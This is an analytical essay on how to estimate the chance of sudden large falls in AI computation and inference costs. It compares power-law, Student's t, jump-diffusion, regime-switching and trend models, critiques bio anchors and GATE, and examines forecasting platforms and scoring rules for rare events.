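Clauset and colleagues also examined 24 real datasets that other researchers had described as power laws, including city populations, wars and earthquakes. Seven failed the test. They could rule out a log-normal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, but a power law fitted that dataset badly too. The only convincing power law was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

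Clauset and colleagues warn that two distributions that fit the data equally well can give very different odds for events outside the range of the data. Suppose a technology's cost falls unexpectedly by at least 0.5 in natural logs in one year out of 10, and by at least 1.0 in one year out of 50. A power law and an exponential tail can both match these frequencies exactly. But the annual probability of an unexpected fall of at least tenfold is about 1 in 350 under the power law and 1 in 3,300 under the exponential. For a fall of at least a hundredfold, the probabilities are about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 5.5 million.

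More frequent data won't solve the problem for AI. The size of the steps in a lowest-price series depends on release dates. OpenRouter's listings include enough price cuts in a single month for a Hill estimate, but so many price changes are temporary that the estimate would measure how hosting companies adjust their prices rather than how quickly AI gets cheaper.

Pooling many technologies gives a large enough sample, but Farmer and Lafond's scaled errors should follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom even if every shock is normally distributed. With enough data, a Hill estimate from those errors would therefore approach 4 whether or not the shocks had fat tails.

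### A bound on events that have not happened

A simpler method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose that some event, such as an unexpected tenfold fall in cost, has the same probability p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

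A price series starting with GPT-3 in 2020 could supply about six yearly changes. Six changes give an upper bound of 39% on the yearly chance of a very large drop, and three give 63%. The 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's study supply 949 yearly changes, which would lower the bound for AI to 0.3%, but only if none of those changes was a very large drop and AI costs behave like those of the 53 technologies.

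Whether the record contains a very large drop depends on the forecast used for comparison. Sequencing costs fell 21-fold in 2008, which left them 14 times lower than the trend of the previous five years predicted. They were only nine times lower than predicted by the average rate of decline over Farmer and Lafond's whole record, which includes the fall itself, and by that measure the fall would not count. A forecaster in 2007 had only the earlier trend, so it seems right to count it. NHGRI also describes the change as a "sudden and profound" departure from the pace of Moore's law.

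The AI record has the same ambiguity. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 75-fold in its first year. That was about six times the fall implied by the thirteenfold trend, but nobody had measured that trend in March 2023. A forecaster who expected prices to follow the cost of chips would have been wrong by a factor of 50. If this fall counts as one very large drop in six years, the upper bound on the yearly chance of such a drop rises from 39% to 58%.

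It is even less likely that AI belongs to the same population as the other technologies. Chemicals account for 574 of the 949 changes, and their makers often share raw materials and business cycles, so the years are not independent. The least volatile records also add very little information. American milk, with 78 changes, has a volatility of 0.02, so a tenfold shock would be more than 100 standard deviations from the trend, and the lack of one is almost no evidence about AI.

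The bound therefore depends heavily on which technologies the forecaster treats as similar to AI:

| Comparison group | Yearly changes | Tenfold surprises | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prices | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| All 53 technologies, if sequencing does not count | 949 | 0 | 0.3% |
| All 53 technologies | 949 | 1 | 0.5% |
| The five that improved fastest | 116 | 1 | 4% |
| DNA sequencing alone | 12 | 1 | 34% |

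The five fastest-improving technologies are probably the best comparison for AI, although even they improved much more slowly than AI prices have fallen. But a forecaster who chooses them partly because one of them had a large jump will overestimate the chance of a very large drop.

### Three obstacles that more data may not remove

A mix of calm and volatile periods can look like a fat tail. Suppose shocks are always normally distributed, with a volatility of 0.2 in nine years out of ten and 1.0 in the tenth. Over a long record, the overall volatility is 0.37 and the kurtosis is about 16. The table compares this mixture with two distributions that have the same overall volatility.

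| Shocks | Tenfold surprise fall | Hundredfold surprise fall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 5 billion | practically never |
| Calm and volatile years | 1 in 940 | 1 in 5 million |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 9,000 |

A forecaster could not distinguish the mixture from the t distribution (the last two rows) using a record that contained a few tenfold surprises and nothing larger. The two call for different responses, because the mixture puts all the risk in the volatile years, whereas the t distribution makes it the same every year. Under the mixture, a forecaster who could recognise a volatile year would know when the risk was high. AI costs do seem to have calm and busy periods, both in Zhu's index and in chip prices.

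It is also hard at first to tell a jump from a change of trend. In October 2008, a forecaster who treated the fall in sequencing costs as a single jump would have expected the old trend to resume and a genome to cost about $94,000 three years later. A forecaster who expected the new pace to last would have predicted about $38. The actual cost was $7,743, far from both. The choice also affects estimates of the tail, because a jump counts as an extreme shock, while later falls are expected once the trend has changed.

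How long it takes to tell them apart depends on the volatility K and the change in drift Δ. The average of m new yearly changes has a standard error of K/√m, so the change in drift exceeds two standard errors only when

m > 4K²/Δ²

If the drift for solar modules doubled from −0.10 to −0.20, the change would take nine years to recognise, given their volatility of 0.15. For AI prices, with a drift of −2.3, Farmer and Lafond's data give two estimates of volatility, 0.92 and 1.77. A doubling of the drift would show within a year at the lower estimate, but only after two or three years at the higher one.

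When a cost has several sources of shocks, the one with the fattest tail determines the odds of extreme changes. The factors in the AI cost identities multiply, so their log shocks add. Suppose hardware costs have normal shocks and algorithmic efficiency has t-distributed shocks with three degrees of freedom. Both have a volatility of 0.3, so each contributes half of the total variance. The chance of an unexpected tenfold fall is about 1 in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from algorithms, because hardware alone would practically never produce a fall that large.

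This makes the best data on AI costs less useful. Chip prices have longer and smoother records than algorithmic efficiency, so a forecaster could measure their volatility quite well. But even with a perfect hardware record, they would learn almost nothing about the chance of a sudden algorithmic improvement. Adding up the volatilities and assuming the total is normally distributed would be worse, because that would put the chance of a tenfold surprise in this example at about 1 in 35 million.

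### Why the average forecast can be infinite

Because forecasters have to estimate volatility, the errors in Farmer and Lafond's method follow Student's t even when the shocks are normal. The t distribution describes the logarithm of cost, and converting it back into dollars has a strange effect. The expected cost is

E[cost] = ∫ e^y f(y) dy

where f is the probability density of log cost y. For large y, the t density shrinks as a power of y, while e^y grows exponentially. The product eventually grows, so the integral is infinite. The amount that a dollar buys is proportional to e^(−y), and the same argument applies at the other end of the distribution. A forecaster would then expect both an infinite cost and an infinite amount of AI per dollar.

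Averages are misleading even when the volatility is known. Suppose AI prices have a drift of −2.3 and a volatility of 1.77, and the forecaster estimates the drift from five past changes. The median price after three years is a thousandth of today's, but the expected price is almost double today's because a few scenarios with enormous increases outweigh all the others.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the median for this reason. The median can be forecast without estimating volatility, and extreme scenarios can't distort it. Other quantiles are also finite, but they depend on the volatility. With a drift of −2.3, an estimated volatility of 0.92 and five past changes, the median forecast is that a dollar will buy ten times as much after a year. There is a 5% chance that it will buy at least 86 times as much, and a 1% chance that it will buy at least 440 times as much.

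### Weitzman's argument and the reply to it

The economist Martin Weitzman made this problem famous in a study of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up now to have one more unit for certain in the future. In his model the answer is

β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where Y is the growth of consumption in logs, β discounts the future and η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit is worth most in a future where consumption has collapsed.

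If Y is normal with a known volatility, the answer is finite. But people have to learn the volatility from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman combines these with prior beliefs in which the probability density of a volatility s is proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge. The resulting density of Y falls with distance from the mean as a power law with exponent n + k. More observations make the tail thinner, but for any finite number of them the exponential still grows faster than the tail shrinks, so the answer is infinite.

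Weitzman's later essay, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes this as a race in the tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise.

Physical and economic limits cut the tail off somewhere, so the expected value is finite. Weitzman accepts this and sets a lowest possible level of consumption. He derives it from the value society places on its own survival, by analogy with the value economists put on reducing a person's risk of death. With η = 2, the lowest level is about 1% of today's consumption if survival is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times.

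Weitzman's central result, the Dismal Theorem, is that the expected value grows without bound as the value placed on survival rises. Enough data will make any fixed limit unimportant, but for any fixed amount of data, a sufficiently remote limit will dominate the answer. Weitzman argues that cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a number that depends mostly on where the analyst made the cut. The economist William Nordhaus criticised the argument, and Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009).

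The same thing happens with AI prices. The table uses the forecast with an estimated volatility of 0.92 and caps each gain at a chosen limit.

| Largest possible gain in a year | Expected amount a dollar buys after a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 29 times today's |
| 1 million-fold | 300 times today's |
| 1 billion-fold | 34,000 times today's |

The median is ten times today's amount in every row. If the volatility were known to be exactly 0.92, the expected amount would be about 17 times today's, and none of these limits would matter much. Because the volatility is uncertain, the reply works only if someone can defend a fairly tight limit.

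### What would limit a fall in AI costs?

A part of the cost that cannot shrink quickly gives a good limit on how far the total can fall. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal power, where fuel makes up about 40% of the cost and the price of coal has shown no long-term decline. Even if power stations were free, the cost of electricity from coal would therefore fall by at most 60%. Using the fuel more efficiently would not help much either, since typical plants already turn about a third of its energy into electricity, and reaching two thirds would only halve the fuel needed.

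Electricity could similarly limit how far the cost of AI falls. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2, including 10 cents for one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Even free chips with the same energy use would make computation only 20 times cheaper. New chips can use less energy per operation, but buyers switch to them gradually, as they did with Blackwell, so a sudden improvement in chip design would take time to reach most users.

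Physical limits allow a far larger drop than this. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second uses more than 200 million times as much energy per operation. Each operation erases many bits, so the possible gain is smaller, but it is probably still too large for the expected value to be useful.

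Cutting markups can also lower prices only so far, as long as sellers cover their costs. If a seller charges five times what computation costs it, a price war can cut its price by at most 80%. But a company with outside money can sell below cost or give its model away, so prices can fall to zero even if there is a limit on how far costs can fall.

The number of operations a task needs is the hardest factor to set a lower limit for. Nobody knows the smallest model that could reach a given score, and a new method can spread without new chips once developers have trained a model that uses it. Buyers might respond to a very large saving by running far more tasks, which would raise the price of chip-hours until chipmakers could meet the demand. That would offset some of the fall in price, but it is hard to say how much. Past attempts to set lower limits are also discouraging, since the cost of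 solar power repeatedly fell below those in energy models.

Some decisions can be made without such a limit. Weitzman makes an exception for risks that affect only a small part of someone's wealth, because the possible loss is then limited anyway. A lender to a data centre, for example, cannot lose more than the loan, however cheap computation becomes. It mostly needs the odds of a moderate surprise, which are easier to estimate. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to five past changes, gives a chance of about 4% or 6%, depending on which estimate of volatility is used, that chip costs will end a year at half their forecast level or less.

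## How do forecasters model sudden cost changes?

AI cost records are too short to show how fat the tail is, so a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a very large drop depends mostly on the choice of model. Many models in use don't include jumps. For models that do, the forecaster has to decide how often jumps happen, how large they are and whether they last.

### One question, three models

The best-tested model is a random walk with normal shocks, which Farmer and Lafond tested by hindcasting costs for 53 technologies. It treats a sudden fall as an extreme draw from the same distribution that produces ordinary years. Forecasters need about five yearly changes to use it. A random walk with Student t shocks also requires the degrees of freedom, which forecasters cannot estimate from short records. A third model keeps normal shocks for ordinary years and adds jumps as separate events.

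Suppose yearly shocks have a scale of 0.7 in natural logs, and the jump model adds a 10% chance each year of an extra fall in cost, with a median of fivefold and a spread of 0.7 in logs. The chance that the cost ends the year at a tenth of the forecast or less is then the chance of a total shock of −2.30 or lower.

With normal shocks this is 3.3 standard deviations, and the chance is 0.05%. With Student t shocks and four degrees of freedom, the chance is 1.5%. In the jump model, a year with a jump has an average shock of −1.61 (the log of a fivefold fall) and a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99. The chance of a tenfold surprise in such a year is 24%, so the chance in any given year is

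0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 2.5%

| Shocks | Cost at a third of forecast or less | At a tenth or less | At a hundredth or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.8% | 0.05% | practically never |
| Student's t, four degrees of freedom | 9.6% | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| Normal plus jumps | 12% | 2.5% | 0.01% |

Of these models, the jump model gives the highest probability to a tenfold surprise. But the t distribution makes a hundredfold surprise about 11 times as likely as the jump model does, because the jumps have a typical size and few are much larger.

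Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the t distribution's larger standard deviation rather than its fat tails. With a scale of 0.7 and four degrees of freedom, its standard deviation is 0.99. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would put the chance of a tenfold surprise at 1.0%. The shape of the distribution matters more in the jump model, which has a standard deviation of 0.88. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a chance of 0.7%, less than a third of the jump model's 2.5%.

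Forecasters can't tell from a short record which model is right, because even if the jump model were true, 53% of six-year records would contain no jump. With a long record, a forecaster who estimates the drift from all the data will count the jumps' average effect, a fall of 0.16 a year in log cost, as part of the trend.

### Jump-diffusion

The economist Robert Merton introduced the continuous version of the third model for share prices in 1976. In a jump-diffusion process, the log price X changes by

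dX = μ dt + σ dW + J dN

The first term is the drift, and the second is a stream of small normal shocks with volatility σ. N counts the jumps, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and J is the size of each jump. If jump sizes are normally distributed, the model has five parameters: the drift, the volatility, the jump rate, and the average and spread of the jump sizes.

Only years with jumps provide much information about the last three parameters. With n jumps in the record, the standard error of the estimated jump rate is about 1/√n of its value, so ten jumps give a standard error of roughly a third of the rate. At one jump per decade, collecting ten takes a century. Share traders avoid this problem because they have daily prices for thousands of companies. Daily AI list prices don't help, because nearly every change in them looks like a jump.

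Modellers of AI markets have tended to include jumps in their models by assumption. *A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization* (2026) models demand for inference as a jump-diffusion process in a simulated economy with its own crypto token. The stated reason is that a model without jumps would underestimate extreme events.

Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, applies the idea to the price of AI tokens. Xing proposes a futures contract, which would let a company fix today what it will pay for tokens later, and tests it on simulated prices. The log price follows

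dX = κ(θ(t) − X) dt + σ dW + J dN

θ(t) = θ₀ + βt + γ sin(2πt)

Here θ(t) is a trend line with a small seasonal wave, and κ measures how strongly the price returns to it.

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 2.5 | Half of any gap from the trend closes in 3.3 months |
| θ₀ | ln 2 | The trend starts at $2 per million tokens |
| β | −0.35 | The trend falls by 30% a year |
| σ | 0.40 | Yearly volatility of the small shocks |
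| λ | 3 | Three jumps a year on average |
| Average of J | +0.10 | The average jump raises the price by about 10% |
| Spread of J | 0.25 | About two thirds of jumps are rises |
| γ | 0.08 | Seasonal swing of about 8% |

Xing calls these values "calibrated" but shows no estimation. The half-life in the table is calculated from κ, whereas Xing gives it as about 2.8 months.

The model's form comes from electricity markets. Power is hard to store and new plants take years to build, so a shortage can briefly push the price to more than 100 times its normal level. Xing argues that token prices will behave similarly, because a popular new application can multiply demand within days while a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. The model's jumps are therefore mostly upward, and Xing assumes that technical progress lowers prices gradually.

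That assumption is hard to reconcile with Xing's own description of algorithmic efficiency as the fastest-growing factor in costs and the "most unpredictable". The equation includes this factor in a straight-line trend. Even the lower of the two rates Xing tries for it, 1.5-fold a year, would by itself reduce the natural log of costs by 0.41 a year, faster than the whole trend.

How likely is a tenfold fall within a year? Small shocks and jumps together add a variance of

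0.40² + 3 × (0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.38 a year

but the pull towards the trend removes most of it. The variance of the gap between price and trend settles at 0.38/(2κ), or 0.076. For two prices a year apart, the change then has a variance of 2 × 0.076 × (1 − e^(−2.5)) = 0.14, a standard deviation of 0.37. A tenfold fall is 1.95 below the expected change of −0.35, or 5.2 standard deviations. If the price starts the year at its expected level, the distance is 7.1 standard deviations.

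The model is a worse fit for the price history that Xing cites. The price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $1.50 in early 2025, a 40-fold drop, or a change of −3.7 in natural logs. The model's mean change over two years is −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the actual drop is almost eight standard deviations from the mean.

Xing could reply that the past is a poor guide. Xing attributes the fall partly to sellers pricing below cost to win customers, and expects it to slow as demand catches up with supply. The contract would also track an average across sellers, and a trend of −0.35 is reasonable for such an index because it lies within the interval of Zhu's main estimate.

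The model's assumptions about jumps are harder to defend. Under them, OpenAI's 80% cut to o3's price would be nearly seven standard deviations from the average jump, and the fourfold rise in the price of Llama 3.3 70B in November 2026 would be about five. The price also returns to its trend so quickly that only 8% of a jump's effect remains after a year. This suits a temporary shortage, but not a better algorithm, whose effect on cost lasts. To include sudden technical progress, the model would need jumps in θ(t) itself, so that the price settled at a new level.

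Some of Xing's results don't match the published equation either. Xing describes the average simulated price as U-shaped, although θ(t) only falls, apart from its seasonal wave. Without futures, a company's yearly token cost in the baseline scenario has a standard deviation of $1.80 per million tokens, more than three times what the parameters imply for the price. The simulations probably include growth in demand that the equation leaves out. Xing's main result, that futures would make token costs 62% to 78% less volatile, depends on these unpublished assumptions.

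### Regimes and change points

In a jump model, costs continue at their old pace after a jump. A regime-switching model is for technologies where that pace itself changes. It has two or more hidden states, which the forecaster has to infer from the costs. Each state has its own drift and volatility, and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed.

Suppose a technology has a slow state (drift −0.4, volatility 0.3) and a fast state (drift −2.0, volatility 0.6). It has been in the slow state, and each year there is a 10% chance that it switches. If the log cost then changes by −1.0, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it has switched at 9%, slightly below the initial 10%, and a forecaster would expect the cost to fall by about 30% the next year. If the log cost instead changes by −1.5, a difference of only 0.5, the chance is 97%, and the forecaster would expect the cost to fall by a further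 80% or so the next year if the fast state persists.

A regime-switching model works well when the data contain many switches between states. The economist James Hamilton popularised the method in 1989 with data covering several American recessions. A model with two states has six parameters (two drifts, two volatilities and two switching probabilities), and there have been only six yearly changes in AI prices since GPT-3 from which to estimate them. DNA sequencing had one fast period, which gives almost no information about how often such periods begin.

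In a change-point model, the drift or volatility changes to a new value at an unknown date and stays there until the next change, with no assumption that old states return. Du's test for a break in May 2024 belongs to this family. Such tests are for finding past breaks, but a forecast also has to allow for future ones. If there is a 10% chance of a new break each year, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 41%.

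Breaks matter most for long forecasts because their effect on the cost keeps growing. If the drift follows a random walk, its contribution to the forecast variance grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies that contribution by eight but only doubles the contribution from jumps. A lender to a data centre with a ten-year life therefore has to account for breaks, which someone setting token prices for next quarter can mostly ignore.

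Forecasters of AI progress often choose change points by hand. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that its capability index has grown 14 points a year "since the introduction of reasoning models", and so treats their arrival as the start of a new trend. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts only two kinks in the history of AI trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete. Two kinks in such a short history make a third quite plausible, but they provide little information about its size.

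### Separate forecasts for hardware and algorithms

Models of AI progress usually forecast the two sources of cheaper training, better chips and better algorithms, separately. They then multiply the two to estimate effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. This lets modellers use a long record for chips and a different kind of evidence for algorithms. But most of these models assume smooth trends with uncertain rates, so they don't include sudden jumps.

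A wide range of forecast costs for 2036 is not evidence that a model allows for surprises in 2027. Suppose each run of a simulation draws a yearly rate of decline at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and keeps it fixed. After ten years, log costs have a standard deviation of 3.0 across runs, but no run contains a sudden drop. A random walk with a known drift and a volatility of 0.3 has shocks every year, but its standard deviation after ten years is only 0.95.

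Uncertainty about a trend is also easy to mistake for a forecast range. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* fitted a line to the logarithm of past training costs and found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (about threefold), with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 0.56. This interval describes the average growth rate. The cost of the next system is much less certain, because individual systems can lie far from the line.

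The best-known model of this kind, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, using separate forecasts of the price of computation, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra discussed sudden changes qualitatively. She expected a one-off gain of about sixfold from specialised chips and saw a substantial possibility of new kinds of hardware that might be orders of magnitude better. She also distinguished steady algorithmic progress from a "breakthrough" that would make an infeasible training run feasible. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for treating the halving time of compute prices and the efficiency of algorithms as single fixed values, and called its results overconfident.

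Forecasters can now check these inputs against five years of data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, were close on spending and computation per dollar but far off on algorithms. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, but the Epoch AI figure Crox used is threefold a year. Over five years, that difference makes a fixed capability about 65 times cheaper to train than they assumed.

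Cotra's forecast used the wrong annual rate of progress, and repeating that mistake every year produced a larger error than most sudden jumps would have. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed progress would be slower than this, because researchers can't directly optimise the cost of a system that nobody has built yet. She had called her hardware forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and had spent the least time on algorithms.

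A distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress would have helped, though choosing one is difficult. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collected estimates of the gain at a fixed amount of computation, ranging from roughly none to tenfold a year. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed Cotra's inputs and got a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, with a tenth percentile of 2025.

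In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, costs respond to investment. If H is the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year and S is the efficiency of software, the price of a unit of effective compute is

1 / (H × S)

The growth rate of each factor depends on research spending R and on the level already reached:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

A positive φ means progress becomes harder as ideas run out. Another factor slows the growth of S towards zero as S approaches its maximum, and H follows the same rules. These equations have no random term, so costs change smoothly unless the user changes the settings. *GATE* has an optional module for uncertainty about how much computation automation will require, but not about how much that computation will cost.

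*GATE* is still useful for working out how a jump would spread. If software suddenly became ten times as efficient, effective compute would rise tenfold at once, because better software improves every chip already installed. If new chips became ten times as good instead, and spending stayed constant, effective compute would rise only about 3.3-fold in the first year, because the improvement applies only to new purchases and old chips leave the stock at about 30% a year. The model also makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive, so a rush to buy chips raises their cost.

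The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's model and *GATE* have a similar loop, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The loop can steepen the trend sharply, but the acceleration comes from the model's equations, not from random shocks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the assumptions about how fast models take on longer tasks, but not those about cost.

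In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began assuming that developers must train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, whereas *GATE* applies software gains immediately. This change makes very fast acceleration less likely. The update's assumption seems more realistic for most algorithmic progress, and under it outsiders would see steady research as a series of steps.

The same update calls steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many AI measures. Its three forecasters adjust the results by hand for what the model leaves out. One, Brendan, lowers the model's 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 to 60%. He also mentions a rumoured backlog of unused gains in pre-training that could put 2026 above the trend. The forecasters can therefore account for a possible jump they know about even if the model omits it. The group also checks *AI 2027*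 against events, and estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This comparison tests the trend but provides little evidence about the chance of a jump.

Among these models, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* comes closest to including a large sudden change. Its simulation starts when AI can fully automate AI research. Progress then speeds up by a factor drawn at random between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year, an eightfold speed-up lasting a full year would lower the computation needed by a factor of 3⁸, or more than 6,500. The simulation thus includes a structural break and a probability distribution for its size. But it assumes the break happens, so it doesn't estimate the chance of one in a given year, and the ranges come largely from judgement.

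### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Human forecasters can consider news that isn't in past cost data, such as a rumoured product launch. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about existential risks and related trends in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Of these, 80 were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three questions were about the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers.

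Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the panel's answers with Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The panel made its forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, but by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of current values suggested that some of the panel's forecasts for 2024 were already inaccurate. The efficiency question also measured progress using the same kind of image-recognition task that had misled Cotra.

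The panel gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. These form a distributional forecast, but they don't show how extreme outcomes outside that range could be. Two panellists could give the same 5th percentile even if only one of them thought a hundredfold surprise was possible.

The percentiles are also hard to combine. For its most aggressive case, the comparison used the 5th percentile for hardware cost and the 95th percentiles for spending and efficiency. It treated the range between this case and the most conservative one as similar to a 90% interval, which is right only if the three quantities always move together. If they are independent and equally uncertain in logs, that range covers about 99.6% of outcomes, far too many for a 90% interval.

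Public forecasting platforms have asked about particular prices. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023) asked in June 2023 whether the input price would fall by at least two thirds, to $10 per million tokens, before the end of the year. The 31 forecasters put the chance at 43%. The question resolved as "yes" on 6 November, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at that price. Roodman later measured a thirteenfold yearly fall in prices, which implies a fall of more than fourfold in the time allowed, but in June 2023 GPT-4 had been on sale for only three months.

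Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* concerned a possible price rise. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and an answer's trading price serves as its probability. The question defined the cost as a weighted average of the input and output prices, with input counted twice, and divided the possible values into five bands. OpenAI charged $75 for input and $150 for output, so the average was (150 + 2 × 75)/3 = $100, the lower limit of the winning $100 to $300 band. Traders gave that band a 95% probability by the end, but the question resolved on the day OpenAI announced the price, so the 95% doesn't show whether they foresaw it.

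Forecasters disagree about what to count as a training cost. In Manifold's *Will it cost less than 100k USD to train and run*, traders gave an 85% chance that someone would beat GPT-3 on all its original benchmarks for under $100,000 by the end of 2024. One trader noted that Meta's smallest Llama 2 model took 184,320 chip-hours to train, which would cost about $92,000 at $0.50 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $184,000, which is over the limit. Another trader, like Cotra, considered hardware and methods separately, expecting cheaper hardware to reduce a $10 million cost to about $1 million and leaving the remaining tenfold reduction to better methods.

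Traders had a similar argument on Manifold's *Will a GPT4 level system be trained*, which asks whether anyone will train such a system for less than $1 million by 2030. One trader objected to counting OpenAI's small open-weight model because it had probably learned from text that other models generated at considerable cost. Another replied that developers reuse such text for many models, so each model's share of the cost is small.

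Manifold's *Will $10,000 worth of AI hardware be able to train a GPT-3* avoids this dispute by excluding better algorithms. It resolves "yes" if $10,000 of hardware can perform GPT-3's training computation in an hour by the end of 2027. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At the price *GATE* uses, $30,000 for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, hardware would have to become about 250,000 times as cost-effective. At the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, that would take 31 years. A "yes" would therefore require a jump in hardware cost-effectiveness far larger than any recorded in other technologies.

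These questions mostly have a few dozen participants and cover one product or threshold each. They don't give a yearly probability of a large unexpected fall, which a forecaster would need to compare them with the random walk or the jump model.

### How to score a forecast of a rare event

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A good rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The event happened, so the Metaculus forecast of 43% scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

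Checking whether the outcome fell inside the range isn't enough to evaluate a full distribution. In Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, the forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 4.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵. The question resolved at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which was inside that range but would also have been inside one ten times as wide.

Two common rules reward narrow forecasts that turn out to be right. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast with the outcome y:

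CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and the term in brackets is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

Suppose two forecasters predict the same average log cost with normal shocks, but one assumes a volatility of 0.7 and the other 1.4. In a year when the log cost misses the forecast by 0.48, about the error in the GPT-4 question, the narrower forecast scores 0.52 higher on the log score. In a year with a tenfold surprise, it scores 3.4 lower, which cancels its gains from six or seven ordinary years. Under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the same surprise cancels the gains from only about three. The log score is therefore better for someone who cares about extreme events, although a single bad year can ruin a forecaster's record.

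Neither rule can make rare events common. Return to the chance of a tenfold surprise fall, which normal shocks put at 0.05% a year and the jump model at 2.5%. Each year without such a fall favours the normal forecast by

ln(0.9995) − ln(0.975) = 0.025

At that rate, the evidence would take about 120 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the jump model. A single tenfold surprise would favour the jump model by ln(2.5/0.05) = 3.9, enough to outweigh almost 160 quiet years.

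Scores can easily favour the wrong forecaster. Even if the jump model is true, there is an 86% chance that the next six years will contain no tenfold surprise, in which case the forecaster who ignored jumps will score better on this question. On average, it would take about 40 years for the evidence to favour the jump model by 20 to 1. Scoring the whole distribution shortens this to a little over 20 years, because smaller jumps also count.

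Forecasters could collect evidence faster by asking about many prices at once. Twenty independent series would supply 120 years of data in six years. But their shocks would probably be correlated, and a price war that affected all twenty should count as little more than one event. Questions can also take years to resolve. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously (Open Philanthropy, 2023).
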